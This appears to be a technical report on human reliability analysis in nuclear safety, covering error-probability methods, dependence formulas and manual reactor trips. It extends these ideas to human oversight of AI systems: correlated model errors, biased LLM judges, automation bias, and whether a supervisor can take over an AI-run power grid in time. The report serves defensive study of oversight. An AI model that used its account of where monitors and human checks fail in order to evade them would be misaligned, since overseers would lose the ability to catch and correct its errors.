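The analyst first defines the failure precisely, for example "the crew does not start auxiliary feedwater within 24 minutes", and then estimates its probability from the task and the conditions. SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC, is one of the easiest methods to follow. The analyst starts with a failure probability of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for carrying out an action, then multiplies each by factors for eight conditions, including time, stress, training and the quality of the displays.

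If there is barely enough time for the diagnosis, the analyst multiplies the starting error probability of 0.01 by 10, which gives 0.1. High stress doubles that to 0.2. Missing or misleading displays multiply the starting value by 50, which gives 0.5 even with plenty of time and little stress. That is not far from the Halden result, where seven out of ten crews with false level readings and a weak pump were late.

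Researchers have developed about fifty methods. The table describes some of those that the Halden study tested.

| Method | How the analyst gets a probability |
|---|---|
| THERP | Splits the task into steps, looks up an error probability for each and adjusts for stress and other conditions |
| ASEP | Uses a shorter, more cautious version of THERP, with a curve that relates failed diagnosis to the time available |
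| SPAR-H | Multiplies a starting value by factors for eight conditions |
| HEART | Picks a general type of task and multiplies by the conditions that make errors likelier |
| CREAM | Rates the working conditions to judge how much control the crew has over events |
| ATHEANA and MERMOS | Look for situations in which the wrong action would seem reasonable to the crew, and rely heavily on expert judgement |

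### When one mistake makes the next more likely

A crew that has misread an accident will probably get the next step wrong too. THERP, which dates from 1983, has five levels of dependence for this. The analyst chooses a level by asking whether the same people perform both actions, close together in time and using the same information. If the second action would fail with probability N by itself, its probability after the first has failed is:

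- zero dependence: N
- low dependence: (1 + 19N)/20
- moderate dependence: (1 + 6N)/7
- high dependence: (1 + N)/2
- complete dependence: 1

With N = 0.01, even low dependence raises the error probability to about 0.06, and high dependence raises it to about 0.5. So a second operator who checks the first from the same screen adds much less reliability than an independent checker would.

Without such corrections, multiplying several small probabilities soon gives an implausibly small result. In its guidance on good practice, the NRC suggests that analysts normally not assign a combined probability below about one in 100,000 to all the human failures in one accident sequence.

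### How far apart the estimates are

The NRC's report on the Halden study assesses 14 sets of predictions, including two from separate teams using SPAR-H. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* reports a dispersion of close to three digits in the calculated and experimental results, which presumably means a factor approaching 1,000. It attributes part of the problem to a lack of clear guidance, which made the depth of the analysis depend on each analyst's knowledge and experience.

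Much smaller errors would still matter. If an operator's estimated probability of failure is 0.01 but could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, the operator might miss as few as one in a thousand failures of the automatic system or as many as one in ten.

Because of this uncertainty, the process industry, which includes chemical plants and refineries, limits the credit given to operators. According to *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* (Rajeshkumar M., 2026), engineers there usually credit an operator who answers an alarm with reducing risk by a factor of ten at most, unless a human reliability analysis supports a larger claim. To claim any credit, they need a clear alarm, written steps, a trained operator and evidence that people can respond in time. The usual time allowed for the response is 10 to 15 minutes, according to the article.

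The operator who answers the alarm must also be a different person from the one who caused the problem. Suppose an operator closes the wrong valve once in ten years, and the plant can tolerate the resulting damage once in a thousand years. If a different operator answers the alarm, with a failure probability of 0.1, the automatic trip behind the alarm can be allowed to fail one time in ten. If the same operator would have to notice the mistake, no credit can be taken for the alarm, and the trip can be allowed to fail only one time in a hundred.

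### What a manual trip adds at American reactors

Nuclear analysts usually credit operators with more than this for tripping a reactor. *Reliability Study* (Eide, Beck and colleagues, 1998) examined the protection systems of Westinghouse reactors, which went through 5,107 trips and tests between 1984 and 1995 without a complete failure. The analysts estimated 98 failures per million demands from that record alone, but believed this was too high. They estimated 22 per million from failures of individual parts, such as relays and circuit cards. When they included an operator who could press the manual trip switch, the estimate fell to 5.5 per million.

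The operator's contribution depends on what has failed, as the breakdown by type of equipment shows.

| Equipment that fails | Failures per million demands, automatic trip only | With manual trip | Chance that the manual trip also fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic that combines the signals | 13 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Channels that measure plant conditions | 5.1 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Trip breakers | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
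| Control rods | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 |

If the logic fails, the trip signals still appear in the control room, and the operator's switch bypasses the faulty circuit cards. If the channels fail, most of those signals are missing, so Eide and colleagues raised the operator's failure probability from 0.01 to 0.5. Pressing the switch has no effect if the breakers or rods stick.

The NRC published similar estimates for other manufacturers' reactors in its *Combustion Engineering Reactor Protection System Executive Summary*, *General Electric Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* and *Babcock & Wilcox RPS Executive Summary*. All three assume that the operator fails one time in a hundred.

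| Reactor design | Failures per million demands, automatic trip only | With manual trip | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combustion Engineering, group 1 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 13% |
| Combustion Engineering, groups 2 and 3 | 7.5 | 1.9 | 75% |
| Combustion Engineering, group 4 | 7.2 | 1.6 | 78% |
| General Electric | 5.8 | 2.6 | 55% |
| Babcock & Wilcox, Davis-Besse | 1.6 | 0.84 | 48% |
| Babcock & Wilcox, Oconee type | 0.78 | 0.0087 | 99% |

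Equally reliable operators remove 13 percent of the failures in one design and 99 percent in another. At the General Electric plants, the manual signal passes through some of the same relays as the automatic one, and both need the same type of valve to drive in the rods. At Oconee, two separate trips drop different groups of rods. At Davis-Besse, both trips drop all the rods, so a fault in the rods defeats every trip.

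The 0.01 in these studies is an assumption. It is reasonable for an action as simple and well practised as a reactor trip, but would be much harder to defend for a crew that has to discover that half of its emergency cooling is unavailable. The failures behind the estimates were also mostly physical. Across all manufacturers, normal wear and out-of-specification parts caused about 80 percent of the common-cause failures, and design and manufacturing caused only about 7 percent.

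### A formula for shared failures

For a digital system with an operator as backup, a simple formula separates the operator's own reliability from what the operator shares with the system:

P = p[d + (1 − d)h]

Here P is the chance that the digital system and the operator both fail on the same demand, and p is the chance that the digital system fails. The share of the digital system's failures that also disable the operator's information or controls is d, and h is the chance that the operator fails in the remaining cases.

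Suppose p is 0.0001 and h is 0.01. If nothing is shared, d is zero, and the digital system and the operator both fail once in a million demands. If one digital failure in twenty also disables the operator's displays or switches, d is 0.05 and both fail about six times in a million. THERP's low-dependence formula, (1 + 19N)/20, makes the same correction, since it equals the bracket in the formula when d is 0.05 and N is h.

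The formula also shows which improvements are worth paying for.

| Case | d | h | Both fail, per million demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing shared | 0 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| One failure in twenty shared | 0.05 | 0.01 | 6.0 |
| The same, with a crew ten times as reliable | 0.05 | 0.001 | 5.1 |
| Better-separated displays and controls | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.0 |

Making the crew ten times as reliable reduces joint failures by only about 14 percent, while reducing shared failures from one in twenty to one in a hundred cuts joint failures by two-thirds. When d is larger than h, an owner generally gains more from separating equipment than from training the crew further.

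The value of d is unknown for an undiscovered defect. If d counts every failure that the manual switch cannot get around, the American trip studies give a rough idea of how much it can vary. Solving the formula for d gives about 44 percent for the General Electric design and about 0.1 percent for Oconee. The shared parts in those plants were valves and rods rather than software, so neither figure applies to a digital upgrade, but 5 percent is not an especially pessimistic guess.

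The formula also omits failures that mislead operators without disabling their displays. Suppose that 5 percent of digital failures leave the crew helpless, 15 percent mislead it so that it fails half the time, and 80 percent leave its information intact. The bracket becomes 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.133, and the digital system and the crew both fail about 13 times in a million. Misleading displays account for more than half of these joint failures.

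### Failing together with nothing shared

Two systems can also fail together because some cases are hard for both. Software researchers worked out the mathematics of this effect in the 1980s while studying N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voting algorithm selects the output.

In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee described the difficulty of a case x by θ(x), the probability that a program by a randomly chosen team would fail on it. Two teams working separately both fail on that case with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all cases, this is

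P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

where E is the average and Var the variance. The variance is zero only if every case is equally difficult. Otherwise the two programs fail together more often than the product of their failure rates predicts, even if the teams never communicate.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs from two different development methods, A and B, which may find different cases difficult:

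P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if the cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

The same equation applies when A is the digital system and B is the crew. In this example, one case in twenty is unusual and much harder for both.

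| Type of case | Share of cases | Digital system fails | Crew fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
| Unusual | 5% | 0.00105 | 0.105 |
| Average | | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The average failure rates are the same as in the earlier example, and their product is one in a million. But the digital system and the crew fail together about 5.75 times in a million demands, nearly always in the unusual cases. Separating the equipment further would not help, because the crew's displays and switches already work perfectly. If the crew failed in 0.05 percent of the unusual cases and 1.05 percent of the ordinary ones, its average failure rate would still be 1 percent, but the two would fail together only about once in two million demands.

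Either pattern is plausible at a nuclear plant. The second software error at Turkey Point depended on a signal arriving within about 60 milliseconds, an interval too short to matter to an operator. But engineers base both the software requirements and the emergency procedures on their understanding of how accidents develop. If they misunderstand an accident, both the software and the procedure may be wrong for it.

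### Experiments with separate programs

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification for deciding whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random cases. The programs were individually very reliable, but two or more failed together in 1,255 cases. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened in about 127 cases, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

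Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of them failed together in 429 cases, against about 115 expected. Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle passing through all three points, which is not always the smallest one that contains them. The mistake appeared in programs written by different companies' agents and in different languages.

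Voting still helped. The average program failed on 387 of the million cases, and the average group of three failed on 131. However, one very bad program with 10,469 failures accounted for more than half of the 387, and the average without it would have been about 173. Voting is good at overruling one bad program, but it cannot correct a mistake that two of the three share.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested groups of programs written by twelve AI models for 224 programming problems. Groups of three programs achieved 43 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and groups of five achieved 44 percent. When all the programs in a group came from one model, the figure was below 30 percent. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming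 language or the wording of the request.

The National Research Council had already warned the NRC in 1997 against relying on "nameplate" diversity, its term for using different programming languages, design teams or vendors, or different designs that meet the same functional requirements. It preferred different functions, hardware and operating systems, and doubted that anyone could establish that two pieces of software performing the same function were diverse.

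An operator may add diversity in name only, even though a person and a computer differ about as much as two backups can. A crew that trips the reactor when a screen shows that the pressure is too high is performing the computer's function with the computer's information. The crew is more likely to catch the computer's mistake if it instead compares pressure, level and flow from separate instruments.

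### Why the software's own number is disputed

All these calculations use p, the probability that the digital system fails, and engineers disagree about whether anyone can estimate it. A program does the same thing each time it gets the same inputs in the same state, so it does not fail at random as a worn relay does. The randomness comes from the plant, which may or may not produce the conditions that trigger a defect. The probability therefore depends on how often these unknown conditions occur.

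In 1997 the National Research Council's committee recommended including software failures in risk assessments because it judged that leaving them out would be worse. It concluded that estimating the probability of a software failure was not very different from estimating that of other rare events, and that random testing and expert judgement could set bounds on it. One member, Nancy Leveson, who had run the 1986 experiment with Knight, disagreed with that conclusion.

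Testing can support a modest reliability claim. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. At ten minutes per test, one rig would need seven months. The tests would also have to resemble real demands, including combinations of signals that the designers did not foresee. British regulators have generally been reluctant to accept a failure probability below one in 10,000 per demand for a single computer-based protection system. Some British analysts have also used one in 10,000 as the lowest failure probability they would claim for one operator, and one in 100,000 for a team.

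Demonstrating a failure probability of one in a million for the software and operator together would take about three million tests, or 57 years on the same rig, and no crew could take part in them. The owner has to multiply separate failure probabilities for the software and the operator instead, which requires an assumption about how dependent their failures are. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence between programs when the reliability claim is very high. The same difficulty applies to assuming independence between a program and an operator.

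Risk analysts who do assign software a failure probability can reach very different conclusions. Rolland and Schneider (2022), in *Lessons Learned in PRA Modeling of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*, modelled a digital sequencer that replaced an analog one. They represented all software failures by a single event that disabled the whole system, and based its probability on the reliability the design process was meant to achieve. Software was then a significant part of the sequencer's risk. They thought this result was too pessimistic but had little data to correct it. For example, when restarting a computer clears a fault, nobody may record that software caused it.

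Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Common Cause Failure Evaluation of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, found much less cause for concern. In their model, a digital system with four divisions reduced the probability of a failed reactor trip from 4.3 to 1.3 per million demands. Stuck control rods accounted for 95 percent of the remaining probability. Software common-cause failures also had little effect on the system that starts emergency cooling.

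For software without much test data, Bao and colleagues trace failures to mistakes by its developers and use human reliability analysis to estimate how likely those mistakes are. The estimate for the software can then be as uncertain as the one for the operator.

The simplest version of the NRC's risk-informed route avoids the dispute by setting p to one. With d at 0.05 and h at 0.01, the formula then gives about 0.06. Suppose an accident would damage the core unless someone acted. An operator alone could then meet the limit of one core-damage event per million years only if the accident occurred less than about once in 60,000 years. If nothing were shared, the accident would have to occur less than once in 10,000 years.

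## Whether people and AI systems fail on the same cases

A person who checks an AI system's work is in much the same position as a control room crew backing up a digital protection system. If the person and the AI system tend to fail on the same cases, the person adds much less protection than if their failures were independent. Most of the evidence concerns large language models, which learn from huge collections of text, and often images, to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks.

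### Copies of one model, and models from different companies

Running a second copy of a model is like adding another division with the same program. A model's output is normally partly random, so a second run may catch an occasional slip, but it will not catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and those of 71 models on another 14,042. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right. In the larger group, the wrong answers matched 42 percent of the time, against about 13 percent if each model had picked a wrong answer at random. In the smaller group, they matched 60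 percent of the time, against 33 percent expected by chance.

Some of this agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, which people might choose too. But Kim and colleagues also found more agreement between models from the same company, and between more accurate models. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

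A backup's value also depends on how often both models are wrong at once. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from an older measure of this overlap:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

Here two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they should agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent of questions. If they agree on 91 percent, k is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probability a model assigns to each answer.

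They then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

Newer models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted answers. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were each right on 91 to 93 percent of 400 pairs. But all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56.

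Hossain and colleagues convert this correlation, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 count as about 1.4 independent judges. The formula measures how much independent evidence the votes contain, but does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

Correlations between pairs also don't show how often the whole group fails together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and any two of them are both wrong on a quarter, as they would be if their errors were independent. All three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, or on none.

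Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same problem. They did so on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 percent), about two and a half times the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. No method of choosing among the models' answers can be right on those problems. However, a program graded the answers, and an error in the answer key would also look like a failure of all 67 models. With only 17 such problems, a few grading errors would change the result considerably.

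Errors are more correlated on some tasks than on others. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors across 62 tasks, while a group of weaker models had correlations of about 0.90. A low correlation on one set of tasks does not show that two models will fail independently on another set, so anyone who wants to back up one model with another has to measure how much their errors overlap on the intended task.

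### A second model as the backup

The figures from Hossain and colleagues give a rough idea of what a second model would catch. If two models have error rates p and q, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

P(both wrong) = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Suppose the first model is wrong 8 percent of the time. The table compares three possible checkers. The smaller model represents a group of freely downloadable models. These were right 66 percent of the time, and their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models.

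| Checker | Checker's accuracy | First model's errors that it catches | Correct decisions that it disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 92% | 40% | 4% |
| A smaller model | 66% | 55% | 33% |
| An imaginary checker with independent errors | 92% | 92% | 8% |

Another leading model, when used as a checker, misses three-fifths of the errors. The smaller one catches more of them but also flags a third of the correct decisions as wrong, so someone would have to resolve many false alarms. Hossain and colleagues found a similar trade-off in voting. Adding smaller models to the leading ones roughly doubled the effective number of independent judges, but on the same 400 pairs a vote of all eleven models was right 91.5 percent of the time, against 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

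A related weakness is that a model grading another model's work can reward mistakes the two share. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, the key overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it counted shared mistakes as correct. All nine models that Goel and colleagues tested as judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after allowing for differences in accuracy. Choosing a judge from another company therefore does not remove the bias.

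A second model that catches 40 percent of errors can still be a useful extra check. But two leading models that share most of their errors would not count as diverse under the nuclear rules.

### Cases that people find easy

People may do better than another model as a backup, since human forecasters seem to differ from one another much more than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models over 568 questions, compared with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human figures come from other research, so different questions may explain part of the gap. The comparison also does not show how often people and models are wrong on the same questions.

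Some tasks are easy for people but still hard for models. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, collected 544 such questions at Google. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The top five of the 18 models tested answered 96 to 98 percent of these questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and when a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, the average for those five fell to 85.8 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter measure, at 92.4 percent, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of all wrong answers.

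These results show that models make some errors a person would easily catch, but they can't be used to estimate how common such errors are because of how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that people could solve it easily and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. These criteria excluded any question that was hard for both people and models.

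Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors in real use, and 900 of them are on cases that people also get wrong. People would succeed almost every time on a test built from the other 100, but a person checking the model's work would catch only about a tenth of its errors. Estimating how well a person would work as a backup requires a sample of real cases, with both the person's and the model's answer to each.

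*HumanSightBench* (2026) avoids part of this problem. It argues that researchers should establish whether people can solve a question without considering how models do on it. Its 2,876 questions about images follow this principle, and models still showed consistent weaknesses on them. It is a fairer test than Humanity's First Exam of how models do on easy visual tasks, but it also leaves out the cases that people find hard.

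On written questions, people's advantage has become much smaller. On SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning and trick questions, nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7 percent. The test's website used to state that they outperformed every model, including one that scored 81.9 percent, but that claim is now crossed out. Similar scores do not show whether people and models make the same errors, because a person and a model that each miss 16 percent of the questions could miss entirely different ones.

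*CogGym* (2026) compares people's and models' responses item by item, using materials from psychology experiments. Its measure, R², is the share of the variation in people's responses that a model's responses account for. The best models reached 0.60 on text, 0.53 on images and 0.23 on video, while groups of people predicted one another's responses with an R² above 0.9. The models' responses therefore differed considerably from people's, especially on video. But many of these responses are judgements rather than right or wrong answers, so the figures are weak evidence of whether people and models make the same errors.

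The differences between people's mistakes and AI systems' mistakes may also shrink. Goel and colleagues cite research from 2021 in which image classifiers trained on more data made mistakes more like people's. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may pick up common misconceptions. A person who shares a misconception with a model will not correct it, even if the two make different mistakes when classifying images.

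### When the person sees the answer first

A person whose errors would otherwise be independent of the machine's may lose that independence after seeing its output. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) analysed this problem for breast cancer screening. A computer aid marks features on the X-ray films for the reader to examine, and the reader decides whether to recall the patient for more tests.

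There are two ways to organize the work. The reader can examine the films alone, then look at the computer's marks and reconsider. In that case, a sign of cancer goes unnoticed only if the reader and the computer both miss it. Alternatively, the reader can look at the films and the marks together. This is faster, but the marks may influence the reader's judgement. Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers would keep to the first procedure even when told to, so they built a model that lets the computer's output affect the reader:

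P(reader fails) = P(reader fails if aid succeeds) × P(aid succeeds) + P(reader fails if aid fails) × P(aid fails)

They worked through an example with illustrative figures. All the patients in it have cancer, so every failure is a missed cancer.

| Type of case | Share of cases | Aid fails | Reader fails when aid succeeds | Reader fails when aid fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
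| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% |

Readers using the aid miss 18.9 percent of these cancers. Making the aid ten times as reliable on easy cases would reduce this only to 18.7 percent, because readers do almost as well on those cases when the aid fails as when it works. The same improvement on difficult cases would reduce it to 17.1 percent, although difficult cases are only a tenth of the total. With a perfect aid, readers would still miss 16.6 percent unless they also changed how they worked.

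The large gap in the last two columns for difficult cases may arise because the aid's failure misleads the reader, or because some films are harder for both the reader and the aid. Telling these causes apart requires testing readers on the same films without the aid.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues made this comparison in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). They chose 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, and deliberately included 20 cancers that the aid had missed. Twenty readers saw the films with the aid's output, and 19 others saw them without it. The table shows how often each group made the correct decision.

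| Case | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, with marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, with marks | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, with no marks | 94% | 88% |

Six of the cancers were probably impossible to see on the films. Excluding those six, readers with the aid were right on 33 percent of the unmarked cancers, and readers without it on 54 percent. Readers had instructions to look at the films in the normal way before seeing the aid's output, but this does not seem to have kept their judgements independent.

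The two groups contained different people, whom the researchers could not assign at random. The readers without the aid also recalled more healthy patients, so they may have been more cautious. But caution alone would not easily explain why the difference was 25 percentage points for unmarked cancers and only 9 for correctly marked ones. Alberdi and colleagues think that readers took the absence of marks as reassurance, and either searched less carefully or dismissed something they had noticed. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output at the expense of one's own judgement.

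Average results can hide this effect. In an earlier trial of the same aid, 50 readers examined 180 cases with and without it, and it made no significant difference to their overall accuracy. Yet a reader's two decisions on the same case differed about 28 percent of the time. Some of those differences were probably random, but the aid's help on some cases may also have offset its harm on others. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, later reanalysed the trial because common assessment methods can miss cases in which an aid makes decisions worse.

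The readers had reason to trust the aid, because they had used it in the earlier trial, where it missed at most about a third of the cancers. Nobody told them it would miss two-thirds this time. Of the ten who later answered a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before.

The exact figures apply to an aid from the early 2000s that could only put marks on a film. A current language model can explain its conclusion fluently, which might influence people more. It may also be right much more often than that aid was, which would give users better reason to trust it and fewer chances to see it fail. Someone who adopts a more accurate system's answers without checking them will make fewer mistakes than before, but will not correct the system's mistakes.

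### When both rely on the same false data

A person can also fail on the same case as a machine without seeing its output. In the mammogram experiment, the aid had missed all six of the cancers that were probably invisible on the films, and most of the senior readers who reviewed them rated five of the six sets of films as technically poor. The poor films caused both the software and the people to miss cancers. False readings similarly misled some of the Halden crews.

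Whether people and AI systems fail on the same cases depends largely on where the error enters. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested leading models on interactive visual puzzles and traced 57 percent of their failures to misreading the screen, most often by misjudging depth. The models often also misread the results of their own actions, so a second look did not correct the mistakes. A person looking at the same screen would probably notice many of these mistakes, but could not do so from the model's description alone.

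The same applies to an overseer who reads an AI system's summary of a medical record or a day's work on a computer. If the summary omits an important fact, the overseer misses it too. Checking the original record solves that problem, but not an error in the record itself. Correcting that would take another source, such as a new test or a call to the patient.

### Working arrangements that keep the person independent

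Several arrangements can keep a person's judgement or information separate from the machine's, but each has a cost.

| Arrangement | How it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The person records an answer before seeing the AI's | The AI's output cannot influence the first judgement | The person has to do the whole task in every case |
| The person does this for a random sample of cases | It shows how often the person catches the AI's errors | Cases outside the sample get no independent check |
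| The AI points out what to examine but gives no conclusion | The person still has to make the decision | People may treat the absence of a warning as reassurance |
| The person uses a separate source of data | One false reading is less likely to mislead both | Someone has to collect the data and keep the source reliable |

Instructions alone are a weak safeguard for the first arrangement, as the mammogram readers showed. Software could enforce the arrangement by hiding the AI's answer until the person has entered one, and by recording both. The person may still change a correct answer after seeing the AI's, but someone can then find the change in the record and review it.

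When a person and an AI system disagree and one action is clearly safer, such as recalling a patient for more tests, the rule can be to take that action if either recommends it. Suppose each misses 10 percent of real problems and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of healthy cases, and their errors are independent. Under this rule, they miss only 1 percent of problems together, but raise false alarms in nearly 10 percent of healthy cases. The rule does not work where both possible actions are dangerous, as when operators must decide whether to stop emergency injection.

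If a person records an answer to every case before seeing the AI system's answer, most of the labour saving is lost. Doing this for only a sample takes less work and provides evidence that tests like Humanity's First Exam cannot. But if the AI system is wrong in 1 percent of cases, 1,000 cases will contain only about ten errors. Even if the person catches all ten, the 95 percent upper bound on the person's chance of missing such an error is 26 percent. To get the bound below 10 percent, the person must catch 29 errors without a miss, which requires about 2,900 cases. At ten minutes each, that is more than 480 hours of work, and someone still has to establish the right answers.

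## Whether people can take over from a failed AI system in time

Even a person able to recognize an AI system's error may do so too late to act. The nuclear requirements for crediting a manual action, which include establishing how much time is available and testing the action with crews, are a useful check on any plan that relies on a person to back up an AI system.

In a hypothetical power grid with 20 substations, an AI system at each substation moves power between lines and transformers and keeps the voltage steady. One supervisor in a control room can switch any substation to manual control. This example gives AI more control than is typical today. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from nine government agencies in seven countries, is a guide to using AI with the computers that control physical equipment. According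 to the guide, companies typically use predictive models close to the equipment and language models mainly in their business networks.

### How long the supervisor has

A nuclear analyst calculates the time available for each of a few dozen events. A grid engineer knows how much load each transformer can carry, but nobody can list every sequence of commands an AI system might send. The engineer can instead assume the worst sequence the equipment would accept, as Preckshot did for failed software blocks. The time available then depends on how much the AI system can change, and how fast.

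Suppose a transformer carries 80 megawatts and can safely carry 115. If the AI system can add 35 megawatts with one command, the load can reach the limit before the supervisor can act. If a simple device outside the AI system restricts any increase to 1 megawatt a minute, even the worst sequence of commands takes 35 minutes to reach the limit. But the device also slows the AI system's response when a line fails and it needs to move power quickly.

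In their joint paper *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) suggested using conventional equipment to keep an AI system's output within a safe range, so that the plant's safety depends less on the AI. They also sort AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how independently the system acts. When a failure would be serious and the system is highly independent, a person may be able to check the output in principle, but not within a reasonable time. Either the AI system then has to work properly, or sturdier equipment has to deal with its failures.

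The supervisor also needs a safe action to take in the time available. A reactor crew can trip the reactor, but a grid has no equivalent action. If the supervisor disconnects an overloaded line, its power moves to other lines and may overload them too. Cutting off customers protects the equipment, but those customers may include a hospital. The supervisor can leave every switch in its current position, but that works only until demand changes.

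### Recognizing a wrong command

Reactor operators can memorize the logic of their circuits, and the three regulators note that operators can readily tell when a circuit isn't working as expected. But many AI systems give users little information about how they reach an output. If the system at one substation sends power by an unusual route, the command looks the same on the supervisor's screen whether the system has found a better route or made a mistake.

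The supervisor therefore needs a cue that doesn't depend on judging the AI system's choices. One option is an alarm that has its own sensor and sounds when a transformer's load passes a fixed level. With the 1-megawatt limit in place, an alarm set at 90 megawatts sounds 10 minutes after the first wrong command and leaves 25 minutes to act. An alarm set at 110 megawatts leaves five minutes. But the load may pass 90 megawatts on a busy evening when nothing is wrong, so the lower setting will cause more false alarms.

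A more elaborate monitor could check each command for signs of error, but CISA advises owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real problems. Suppose one command in 10,000 is wrong, and the monitor flags 95 percent of wrong commands and 1 percent of correct ones. Among 10,000 commands, it will raise about 100 false alarms and one real one. A supervisor who has checked 100 false alarms may check the next alarm less carefully.

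CISA also warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. Automation bias, which has been seen in mammogram readers, may lead a supervisor to stop watching a system that nearly always works. The regulators write that such a person "is no longer an effective backup to the AI system".

### Taking control and knowing what to do with it

The supervisor's command must reach the equipment without passing through the AI system, just as a reactor operator's switch must connect below the failed software. This may be harder with purchased equipment. CISA notes that some industrial devices now have built-in AI and may need an internet connection to work. It advises owners to check whether a device can run offline and to keep the ability to turn AI features off.

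The supervisor also needs readings that the AI system hasn't processed. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against other sources, such as voltage readings, vibration sensors or their own senses. Staff in a control room 50 kilometres from the substation can't use their own senses, so the owner may have to send someone there, and the travel time counts towards the time required.

A written response for the substation would have to cover more than pressing a switch, because the supervisor also has to find out which changes the AI system has made, decide which ones to reverse, and reverse them in an order that doesn't overload another line. The three regulators add the step of deciding when and how to return control to the AI, which a nuclear procedure for a failed trip doesn't need. If the supervisor returns control before anyone has found the cause, the system may send the same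 wrong commands again. Something similar happened on the Lion Air aircraft's second-to-last flight when the pilots turned the electric trim back on.

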